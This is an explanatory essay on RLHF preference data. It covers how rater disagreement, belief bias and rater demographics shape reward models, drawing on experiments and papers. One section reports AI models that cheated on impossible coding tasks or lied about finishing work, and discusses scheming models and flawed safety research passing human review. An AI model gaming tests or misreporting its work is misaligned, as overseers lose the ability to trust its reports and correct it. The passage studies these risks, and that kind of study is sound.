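Adding an answer C to the example can change which answer comes first. If the 60% group ranks the answers A, B, C and the 40% group ranks them B, C, A, then A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, so its Borda count is 0.60. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for a count of 0.70. B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Adding C helped the minority here, but adding a different answer could have hurt it.

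Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If members of the 60% group falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 0.40 and A wins again.

Shirali and colleagues found the same dependence on the dataset in direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one example, raising a third answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% reversed the order of the other two. They also applied Borda count to a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The top-ranked response was only the second or third choice of each political group, and it lost first place when the researchers moderately changed how often each response appeared in comparisons.

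So far the raters have voted without noise. Noise can help, because people who care more about an answer may choose it more consistently, which reveals how strongly they feel. But compromise answers can still win when they shouldn't. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups compare summaries. The first group values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second values short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. If each group votes according to the Bradley-Terry formula, medium summaries win about 50.3% of their comparisons with either rival, so they receive the highest score.

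### Why anonymous labels are not enough

A developer who wanted the average value instead of the Borda count could not recover it from anonymous comparisons. If the minority's values in the two-answer example were 0.5 and 0.6 instead of 0 and 1, every vote would stay the same, but A's average would be 0.56 and B's would be 0.54. No algorithm given only the votes can determine which answer has the higher average.

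The problem persists when raters are noisy. Suppose 60% of raters choose A nine times in ten, and the other 40% choose it once in a hundred. Together they choose A 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the larger group prefers A by about 2.2 points and the smaller group prefers B by about 4.6, so B leads by about 0.5 on average. But the pooled votes would look identical if every rater chose A 54.4% of the time, and then A would lead by about 0.2. A record of who gave which label would distinguish these cases, because the developer could calculate each group's choices separately. (It would not be enough if raters never wavered. They would have to say how much each answer mattered to them.)

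Such records are of limited help. Shirali and colleagues found that linking two labels from the same rater allows an approximate correction, but learning the policy that is best on average across groups requires feedback from every group on each item. Even with that feedback, the direct training method they derived can use only the items on which all groups agree, and they prove that no direct method of this kind can use the rest. The alternative is to train separate reward models, which takes more computing and storage.

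Without records, a developer can at least look for signs of a divided workforce. A method from Siththaranjan and colleagues predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in predicted scores on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and only 53% when the two were combined. A wide range is a sign that something unrecorded is affecting the labels, but it does not show whether the cause is a difference in values or plain inconsistency, since both widen the range.

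### When a premise is false

If a rater labels the claim that Los Angeles lies west of Reno as true, a developer who keeps that label in the name of pluralism is preserving a factual error. Many supporters of pluralism accept this. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) endorses the criticism of a single training target but limits pluralism to legitimate trade-offs between values, above what it calls an "objective floor". *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021) concedes that keeping several labels can make data less reliable when the question is nearly objective.

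Separating legitimate disagreement from error is harder. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". The answer "Los Angeles" might pass that test on popularity alone. They mean the category to cover questions with no single established answer, but somebody must first decide which questions those are. They also recognise the risk of false balance, and suggest that a model could indicate how much support each answer has.

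Aroyo and Welty go further, claiming that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Their own results give a reason to doubt this. One sentence mentioned only a relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease, but medical experts marked it as stating that haemophilia causes the disease, which they knew to be true. Aroyo and Welty treat this as a weakness in the experts' labels, which makes sense only if there is a fact about what the sentence says.

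Coyne's more workable answer is to divide a grading task into parts and assign each part a role. For the elder-care answer, people who know the care system could check what a home costs and what help is available. A representative sample could judge how to weigh a parent's needs against a daughter's career, and the company could set the tone. This requires more raters and more computing, and the developer must still decide how much each part counts towards the final reward. Coyne notes that this weighting must also be assigned to one of the three roles.

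Many answers don't divide neatly into facts and values. Who won the 2020 US election is a matter of fact, but Coyne leaves the decision about whether a chatbot should say who won to public authority. In the elder-care answer, calling the move to a care home "neglect" would both describe the father's situation and condemn it. Choosing what to mention also involves values, since one grader may consider the daughter's lost income central and another may think it irrelevant to a duty. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) observes that such disagreements are partly about "which facts matter and how", so agreeing on every fact would not end them.

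A verdict about values can also depend on a factual mistake that the grader never mentions. Suppose a grader recommends the care home because she wrongly believes the state will pay for it. She may answer the question about duty sincerely, and the developer will record her vote as a difference in values, even though she would change her vote if she saw the bill.

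## The view that graders' beliefs make them miss the truth

People who hold the third view think that many outputs deserve a particular score, and that a grader's existing beliefs can keep her from giving it. They think the grader who chooses the care home because she believes the state will pay has made a mistake, and that a developer who treats her choice as an expression of her values preserves that mistake.

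To test this view, researchers need to identify wrong scores without relying on someone else's beliefs. Psychologists had two ways to do this long before people began grading chatbots. Some used logic problems, which have provable answers. Others showed different people the same work with only the conclusion changed. If the same methods score high with one conclusion and low with another, at least one of the scores seems wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

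### Accepting arguments by their conclusions

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) measured it with short passages on topics such as smoking and police dogs. Each passage contained two premises, and students had to assume that everything in it was true and say whether a given conclusion followed.

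One pair of premises was that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people find hard to believe. The premises don't imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because every addictive thing might be an expensive cigarette. But that conclusion is true in real life, and students tended to accept it. The table shows how often students accepted each kind of argument in three experiments.

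| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64) | Experiment 3 (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, validity made no difference to how often students accepted a believable conclusion. The third experiment more strictly instructed students to answer yes if and only if the conclusion followed, but they still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found the effect again in 157 people, who were slower and less accurate when logic and belief conflicted.

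*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, gives two main explanations for why logic matters less when the conclusion is believable. People may check the logic only when they dislike the conclusion, or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. Evans and colleagues also suggested that the "unbelievable" conclusions in their own materials may have been only mildly unbelievable, which would have given students less reason to reject them.

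If the first explanation is right, graders are most likely to miss a bad argument when they agree with its conclusion. Asking graders for their reasons might show who checked the argument. In the second experiment, 48 students explained their answers. Of the 29 who accepted a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, 24 mentioned both premises, compared with one of the 19 who rejected it. But the students may have made up some of these explanations after deciding.

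### Rating evidence by its result

Most outputs give evidence rather than proof, so graders have to judge how good the evidence is. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't. The researchers varied which design went with which result, so neither result had the better design overall. On a scale from −8 to 8 for how well each study was conducted, supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points higher than the other, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower.

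In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people recruited online and found gaps of 3.2 points among supporters and 2.8 points among opponents.

The original experiment's second finding, that each side reported a stronger opinion after reading both studies, has held up less well. Guess and Coppock point out that everyone in the original had read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no comparison group. When they randomly assigned people to different mixtures, both sides moved towards the evidence they had read. They also report that no replication has found polarization when researchers measured opinions before and after instead of asking people how much they had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization occurs infrequently after people read mixed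 evidence.

For AI oversight, the ratings matter more than the polarization, because the reward model receives only the score. A grader may learn something from an answer and still score it unfairly.

### Reviewers and an impossible sample

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested how experts review work in their own field. He sent a short manuscript to 75 guest reviewers of a behaviourist psychology journal and got 67 reviews back. The manuscript described an invented study of whether rewarding children for an activity undermines their interest in it, which behaviourists generally denied. One group of reviewers read that reward had increased the children's interest. For another group, Mahoney swapped the labels on two of the curves, so that reward appeared to reduce it. Every reviewer read the same description of the methods.

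On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers gave the methods an average of 4.2 when the result supported behaviourism and 2.4 when it didn't. Their average recommendation on publication was 3.2 in the first group and 1.8 in the second. A third group saw no results and gave the methods 3.4.

The most telling result came from a typing error. The manuscript described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Only three of the 12 reviewers who read the welcome result noticed, compared with ten of the 14 who read the unwelcome one. The error was real, so the sceptical reviewers' beliefs made them better at finding faults. The sympathetic reviewers mostly missed it, though they were equally capable of finding it.

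The groups were small, and the confidence interval for the difference in methods scores ran from 0.34 to 3.78. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' outlook from the journal they worked for, and had no group of anti-behaviourists to test for the opposite pattern. The methods scores were also noisy. Reviewers expected them to agree at about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual figure was 0.03.

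A larger trial tested a related bias. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, reports that 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read a manuscript that reported either a positive finding or no difference between treatments. According to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*, reviewers scored the identical methods sections higher in the positive version (8.24 against 7.53) and found fewer errors in that version (an average of 0.41 against 0.85). These reviewers may have preferred positive findings regardless of their own theories. Such a preference explains Mahoney's result less easily, because both of his versions reported a clear effect of reward, in opposite directions.

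The bias may also be smaller than these experiments suggest. Discover's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results* describes a more recent, preregistered experiment in which reviewers preferred significant results, but not by a huge margin. The few earlier studies with similar designs had generally found larger effects.

### Matching the user's views in RLHF data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in RLHF data. They had a language model describe how the answers differed in about 15,000 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, for example in truthfulness or friendliness. They then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was among the best predictors, although raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

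In that dataset, the raters wrote the users' side of the conversation themselves, so an answer that matched the user's views often matched the rater's. But raters could have been role-playing users whose views they didn't share, or could have preferred agreement because it was polite. Telling these explanations apart would require raters who hadn't written the conversation and whose beliefs had been recorded.

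Later evidence doesn't separate them either. Shapira and colleagues' tests of reward models and OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update are relevant to how optimisation can amplify a bias towards agreement, but neither shows what individual raters believed.

### Modelling what the grader believes

A developer who knew what a grader believed could correct for those beliefs. Lang and Forré proposed treating a grader's feedback as a judgement of the behaviour the grader thinks has happened, and worked out mathematically when this recovers the right objective.

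They describe a piece of AI behaviour by the strength of each feature that matters to the grader, such as whether a program works or contains a security hole. The grader attaches a weight to each feature, positive if she likes it and negative if she doesn't. The true value of the behaviour is then

value = sum over features of (actual strength × weight).

The grader can only respond to what she believes is there, so her score is

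score = sum over features of (believed strength × weight).

The weights are the same in both equations. A developer who knows the believed strengths can work out the weights from the scores, then apply them to the actual strengths to get the true value. In a simple example from the paper, a developer wants to write stories for a child called Alice, and knows that only four features matter to her. Alice scores four stories:

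| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The weights are r, n, s and m, in the order of the columns. Story 2 gives n + m = 1, so n = 1 − m. Story 4 gives 3n + 2m = 4, and substituting for n gives 3 − m = 4, so m = −1 and n = 2. Stories 1 and 3 then give r = −2 and s = 1. So Alice likes non-linear and scary stories, and dislikes moral lessons and rule-breaking. The developer can now predict that she would give a 3 to a story with one unit each of non-linear storytelling and scariness and neither of the other features.

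Alice understood her stories correctly, so her scores needed no correction. Lang and Forré also consider a programmer who misses a security hole in a working program. Suppose she gives working code a weight of 1 and a security hole a weight of −5. Because she misses the hole, she gives the program a score of 1. A developer who assumes she saw the hole would conclude that holes don't bother her. If the developer knows she missed it, this score provides no information about how she weighs holes. But if she then spots a hole in another working program and gives it −4, the developer can work out the weight of −5 and correct the first program's score from 1 to −4.

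The correction works only if she notices a security hole at least once. If she never does, her scores are consistent with any weight on security holes, even a positive one. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity about the objective. The model can be complete even if the grader misreads many outputs, provided that she sometimes recognises each kind of problem that can occur.

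The method corrects the grader's beliefs without changing her values. In the elder-care case, it would treat the mistaken vote as a vote for a free care home, then use the same weights to work out what she would think of an expensive one. Someone who thinks graders can legitimately differ about values could accept the method, because two graders with accurate beliefs could still have different weights.

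#### Covering the true belief model

No developer has a list of everything a grader cares about, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement that the developer know the grader's belief model exactly. A substitute model covers the true one if, for any weights the grader might have, some weights on the substitute's features produce both the same true values and the same scores. They prove that if the substitute is also complete, any weights on its features that reproduce the grader's scores give the right objective.

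For example, a substitute model might have separate features for rule-breaking by children and by adults, although Alice doesn't distinguish them. Giving both features a weight of −2 would reproduce her scores and her true preferences, so the substitute covers her model. But it has one more feature than her model, so the developer needs more feedback to make it complete. In general, a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one.

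Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model's internal representations as the substitute's features. One version of the model would represent what the AI actually did, and another would represent what the grader believed it had done. The developer would learn weights that predict the grader's scores from the second version, then apply them to the first.

The difficult part is getting a model to share a grader's blind spots. If the grader can't see something, as with the robot hand, the developer can show the model the same limited view. If the grader sees everything but doesn't understand it, the paper suggests asking the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model. The paper calls this the most speculative part of its proposal. A model told to think like a human may imitate a person's answers while still representing the security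 hole internally.

The theory also assumes that value is a weighted sum of features and that graders can report exact scores. Graders usually compare answers, which leaves an unknown constant in the scores. That constant could distort the result when researchers use the internal representations of real models. Lang and Forré ran no experiments, and suggest starting with simulated graders whose beliefs the researchers already know.

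### Training towards the errors reviewers miss

The risk is greatest when AI systems do work that people struggle to check. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents research how to make more capable AI systems safe. This research informs an estimate of how likely the next system is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. They argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

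They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one. Theorem proving falls outside this group because experts can reliably agree on whether a proof is correct.

Suppose an agent writes 100 flawed papers. Half contain a kind of mistake that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and half contain a kind they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers approve 5 papers from the first half and 45 from the second, so the hard-to-spot mistakes make up 90% of the flawed papers that get through. Training the agent on the reviewers' approval teaches it to avoid the mistakes they catch and gives it no reason to avoid the rest. Human researchers also want to satisfy reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research will be optimised more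 strongly for approval.

If reviewers are like the students in the logic experiments, they will often miss the flaws in arguments for conclusions they already believe. Training on their approval would then produce more of these flawed arguments. A safety team that expected its new model to be safe would be especially likely to receive a persuasive but flawed argument that it is safe.

AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that creates a secret test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", a name that could reveal the test to the model taking it. Papers can share mistakes, too. If ten papers each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is at least 20%.

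Human reviewers may be unable to understand some good research, because an AI system could rely on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns it has learned from more data than anyone could read. Bowkis and colleagues emphasise that reviewers could not find errors in such an argument, but they would have just as much trouble recognising a sound one. If reviewers rejected every argument they couldn't follow, training would favour familiar reasoning over correct reasoning, and if they approved such arguments on trust, their scores would not show whether the reasoning was correct.

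Scientists usually correct errors like these over time, as physicists did when they abandoned the idea that light travels through a medium called the aether. Bowkis and colleagues don't think alignment researchers can count on this, because people might discover the error only after releasing a dangerous system.

The argument is hard to test directly because it concerns errors that reviewers don't notice. The paper cites models that cheated on impossible coding tasks or lied about finishing their work, but researchers caught these cases, so they show only that models produce misleading work. A better test would use problems that only experts can judge. Non-experts would review the AI's work, and experts would then count the mistakes the non-experts had missed. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar studies, including one in which an AI hides errors in a collection of papers for reviewers to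 find.

### When a prior belief is good evidence

One objection is that people should use what they already know. A grader who reads that a new diet cures diabetes has good reason to doubt it, even if she can't find a flaw in the study. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, notes that not every bias violates a norm of good reasoning. Benoît and Dubra, in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even the polarization in the death penalty experiment is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

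The standard rule for combining a prior belief with new evidence is

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose a grader gives the diet claim a 5% chance of being true and thinks that 60% of studies like this one are sound. A sound study always gets the right answer, while an unsound one gets it half the time by luck. A study would support the claim 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so a supporting study multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four. The chance that the diet works rises from 5% to about 17%. The same study would have raised a 50% chance to 80%, so the grader is right to give the surprising claim a lower score for accuracy.

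She is also right to become suspicious of the study. Unsound studies are more likely than sound ones to support a false claim, and this claim is probably false, so the chance that the study is sound falls from 60% to about 13%. But she would be wrong to weigh the evidence again using the 13%. The study would then multiply the odds that the diet works by only 1.3, and she would put its chance of working at about 6% instead of 17%. She would be counting her doubt about the claim twice, against both the claim itself and the evidence for it.

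To be reasonably cautious, the grader must therefore weigh the evidence as she would have before learning what it showed, and only then combine it with her prior belief. If she would have called the same study strong evidence had it supported a conclusion she liked, she must treat it as equally strong evidence for the one she doubts.

A developer can cause double counting even when graders reason correctly. If a scoring form has separate scores for plausibility and quality of evidence, a surprising claim can lose points on both, and adding the scores counts the surprise twice. Treating several graders' verdicts as independent evidence has a similar effect when they all started with the same doubt.

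The objection weakens some of the experiments more than others. Mahoney's reviewers might have inferred from an unlikely result that something had gone wrong in the study, and lowered their methods scores. The same could be true of people rating the death penalty studies. It also makes sense for a busy reviewer to check surprising papers more carefully. But both versions of Mahoney's manuscript contained the impossible sample, and failing to check a paper is no reason to give its methods a higher score.

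The results of the logic experiments are the hardest to dismiss. The students had to assume that the premises were true and judge only whether the conclusion followed. Half of the believable conclusions and half of the unbelievable ones were valid, so a conclusion's believability didn't indicate whether it was valid.

A grader who counts a prior belief only once can still give the wrong score, because the belief can be false. A grader who is sure that Los Angeles lies west of Reno could give proper weight to the longitudes in the chatbot's answer, decide that they were more likely to be misprinted than she was to be mistaken, and mark the correct answer wrong.

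## How much the rater's identity changes preference data

Developers rarely know what a rater believes about particular moral or factual questions. They are more likely to know the rater's age, gender, ethnicity or politics, which researchers often use as a proxy for outlook. If most disagreement is noise, two large groups of careful raters should give each answer nearly the same average score. If raters disagree because of legitimate differences or mistaken beliefs, groups with different experiences may give different averages, and which group developers hire from could change the model.

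Outsiders can rarely check this on commercial models. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis that found major developers virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds after 2022. Most of the evidence therefore comes from public datasets and small models.

### Toxicity and safety labels

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 short posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English, and five were merely vulgar. The raters then answered questions about their identity and attitudes. The table shows how some of these characteristics related to racism ratings for the five prejudiced posts. The last column is the share of the variation between raters that each characteristic accounts for on its own. (The shares overlap, so they can't be added.)

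| Rater characteristic | Direction of racism ratings | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | Lower | 33% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | Higher | 28% |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | Lower | 22% |
| Conservative politics | Lower | 19% |
| Being a woman | Higher | 3% |

Black and white raters did not differ significantly in their racism ratings of these posts. They differed slightly on offensiveness, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5.

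The belief scores had an advantage as predictors because they covered almost the same subject as the posts. Someone who denies that racial inequality exists is unlikely to find "Where is white history month?" racist. Which beliefs predicted the ratings depended on the type of post. Racist beliefs explained less than 1% of the variation in racism ratings for posts in African American English. For vulgar posts, respect for tradition explained about 6% of the variation in offensiveness ratings, more than any other reported predictor.

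Most datasets have only three to five ratings per item, too few to compare groups. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 US raters judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They discarded 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. Because the remaining 104 all saw the same conversations, differences in content can't explain a gap between groups. But each ethnic group contained only 13 to 25 people, and collecting thousands of ratings from 22 Latine raters doesn't make those raters more representative. Which group agreed most among themselves also depended on the measure, with Latine raters highest on inter-rater reliability and white raters highest on the share choosing the most popular label.

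PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, records raters' countries and separates conversations about values and controversies from ordinary ones. Participants held their own conversations, so a gap between countries may reflect what people asked as well as how they judged the replies. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) compares models' answers to US opinion polls with those of demographic groups. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) highlights that study's finding that chat models asked to answer as a member of a group put most of their probability on a single answer, which hides disagreement within the group. Such comparisons can identify whose opinions a model expresses, but those opinions may come from its original training text instead of its raters.

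### Ratings from 1,095 people

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, studied both the raters and the models trained on their ratings. After excluding roughly a quarter of recruits for failed attention checks and other signs of carelessness, they had 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers on five scales, giving 27,375 ratings.

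All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile. A small model without safety filtering wrote the answers, and the researchers sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that each answer was toxic, stereotypically biased, helpful, sensitive or emotionally aware. Emotional awareness (EA) means correctly identifying the user's emotions and taking them into account.

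The researchers estimated the effect of each demographic trait while holding the others constant and allowing for individual differences between raters. They report that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on EA than white participants did. In the paper's detailed results, conservatives rated the answers 27.1% higher on EA than liberals did. The paper elsewhere gives this difference as 27.9%, which is the figure for the sensitivity scale.

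Most of the other comparisons showed no significant difference. Germans and Americans didn't differ significantly on any scale, politics had no clear effect on toxicity ratings, and gender had no clear effect on EA ratings. Of 70 estimates, seven were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce three or four. The toxicity gap between men and women (p = 0.002) and the EA gap between Black and white raters (p = 0.001) are unlikely to be due to chance, but the conservative gap on EA (p = 0.01) is less certain.

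### What an 18% gap means

Ali and colleagues estimated that a man's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times those of a comparable woman. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a 50% chance has odds of 1 and an 80% chance has odds of 4. The claim that men found the answers "18% less toxic" is based on this odds ratio and does not mean that their average score was 18% lower.

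The same odds ratio produces different gaps between groups depending on how likely the comparison group (women, liberals or white raters) is to agree with the statement. The first column of the table gives that likelihood, and the other columns give the corresponding likelihood for each group in the study.

| Comparison group | Men, toxicity | Conservatives, EA | Black raters, EA |
|---|---|---|---|
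| 20% | 17% | 24% | 26% |
| 50% | 45% | 56% | 59% |
| 80% | 77% | 84% | 85% |

The "44%" gap is therefore at most about nine percentage points, and the "18%" gap at most about five.

A percentage gap also doesn't show how much people vary within each group. A standardized effect size accounts for this by dividing the gap by the standard deviation. In the statistical model used here, ratings reflect an underlying scale on which random variation has a standard deviation of about 1.81. The gap between men and women on that scale is 0.197, or 0.11 standard deviations. The gaps on EA are 0.13 for conservatives and 0.20 for Black raters. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, and these effects would be smaller if the calculation included lasting differences between individual raters.

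An effect size cannot show which group is right. Men may have overlooked insults, women may have seen insults where there were none, or the two groups may have differed on how rude something must be to count as an insult.

### Training a model on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, using direct preference optimisation. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' responses from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Models trained on contrasting groups did not differ significantly on the scale they had not been trained on.

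The EA results seem backwards, because conservative and Black participants had given the higher EA ratings. These participants may have given credit to answers that GPT-4o-mini would have marked down, and the models trained on their ratings may have learned to write such answers. Those models might have been more emotionally aware by the participants' own standards, but testing this would have required people from each group to judge the finished models. The researchers checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but they didn't measure whether liberal and conservative readers would agree with it equally often.

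It is also unclear how much of the difference came from the groups' identities. All seven models learned from the same sets of ratings, so a quirk in one set could have affected every model in the same way. Two random groups of raters would also have produced somewhat different models, but the experiment didn't include random groups for comparison. Agreement within the groups, corrected for chance, was only 0.33 to 0.44, so one conservative's toxicity rating predicted another's poorly.

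### Keeping disagreement or taking a vote

The researchers also tried five ways of handling disagreement among raters. The table shows how much each reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
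| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that voting suppresses minority perspectives. But averaging, which also reduces each answer's ratings to one number, did almost as well as keeping every rating. The benefit may therefore have come mostly from using how strongly each person felt, rather than from keeping minority views separate.

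Majority voting was also at a disadvantage in this experiment. Each answer had only about three raters, who used a five-point scale. If they chose 2, 3 and 5, there was no majority, and the researchers picked one of the ratings at random. That may be why voting did little better than using a single rater. The unanimous condition had little data left because raters disagreed on 85.3% of the answers.

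The main objection to majority voting is that it serves minority raters poorly, and lower toxicity doesn't show that they were better served. The toxicity scores can still be used to compare the sizes of the effects. Switching from majority voting to using every rating changed the score by 0.084, more than twice the gap between models trained on men's and women's ratings. Replacing the five-point scale with a yes-or-no label worsened the score by 0.044, slightly more than that gap.

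### Predicting an individual rater

If demographics were a good guide to outlook, they should help predict how an individual will rate something. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

They started with a model that learned each rater's habits separately, then added components shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into false groups of the same sizes. On a 100-point measure of accuracy, the model scored 68.0 for men without group information, 67.7 with the real groups and 67.6 with the false ones. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. None of the differences was significant for any group.

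This doesn't prove that demographics are uninformative, because the model had each person's past labels. If being a woman affects how someone labels comments, her past labels already reflect it. A fairer test is to predict the ratings of people whose labels the model doesn't have.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues ran that test two years later. They combined five datasets, including DICES, for a total of 147,297 labels from 2,614 US raters. They trained a model to predict each label from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus the rater's ID number. For raters in the training data, demographics improved predictions, but ID numbers improved them much more, and using both was no better than using ID numbers alone. Demographics barely improved predictions for new raters compared with using the text alone.

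The researchers also worked out why demographics had seemed to help. Some raters had a combination of traits that nobody else in the test data shared, so the combination worked as a unique ID. Predictions improved most for these raters, but didn't improve consistently for raters with common combinations, where any real effect of demographics should have appeared.

Other studies give mixed results on how much raters' demographics matter. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which adding demographics to the text improved predictions of ratings, while adding raters' identification numbers made predictions worse than using the text alone. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites one study that linked ratings to age, gender, race and education, and an analysis of eight datasets in which such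 traits explained only a limited part of the variation between raters.

Some earlier findings of demographic differences may come from counting the same people too many times. If one unusually strict woman rates 50 comments, an analysis that ignores who gave each rating will treat her as 50 strict women. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed 13,036 offensiveness ratings from 262 people, a dataset in which previous researchers had found demographic differences. When they allowed each rater a personal baseline, no trait had a clear effect on its own, and they found the same in a hate speech dataset with 1,385 raters. Their method shrinks small effects towards zero, so they could have missed a slight gap. They did find that hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters', a difference that an average over all comments could hide.

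Groups of raters can also differ sharply when the text explains most of the variation in labels. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in a set of sexism labels, with demographics and all other factors accounting for the remaining 8%. Yet raters from Africa were far less likely to call a tweet sexist, with an odds ratio of 0.06. A gap that large can add little to the total variation if few raters belong to the group.

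Knowing a rater's identification number helps predict their ratings, which shows that raters differ in stable ways. If they differed only through random slips, the number would not help. This is a problem for the view that most disagreement is noise. But some of the stable differences have nothing to do with raters' views. Some raters habitually choose 4 where others choose 3, and a careless rater who always gives the same label is very easy to predict.

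These datasets also leave out the widest differences in outlook. Neither study by Orlikowski and colleagues included politics, and both used only US raters, so they can't rule out a large gap between raters in Georgia and the Netherlands on the elder-care question.

### A gap between overlapping groups

A real difference between groups can still be almost useless for predicting how an individual will rate. Suppose women rate the toxicity of an answer at 54 out of 100 on average and men rate it at 50, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. The gap is 0.2 standard deviations, about the same as the EA gap between Black and white raters.

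A study with 500 women and 500 men would detect this gap almost 90% of the time. But a randomly chosen woman would give a higher score than a randomly chosen man only 56% of the time. Predicting the overall average of 52 for every rater would typically be off by 20.1 points. Predicting the average for the rater's gender instead would reduce that error to 20.0.

In the same data, about 9.7% of women and 6.7% of men would score the answer above 80, so women would be 45% more likely to call it extremely toxic. A headline with that figure would be accurate but could hide how similar the two groups are.

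The gap could still matter in training, because a reward model learns from many raters at once. An all-female workforce would score the answer four points higher than an all-male one, and hiring more people would not shrink the gap, because the offset is shared across raters.

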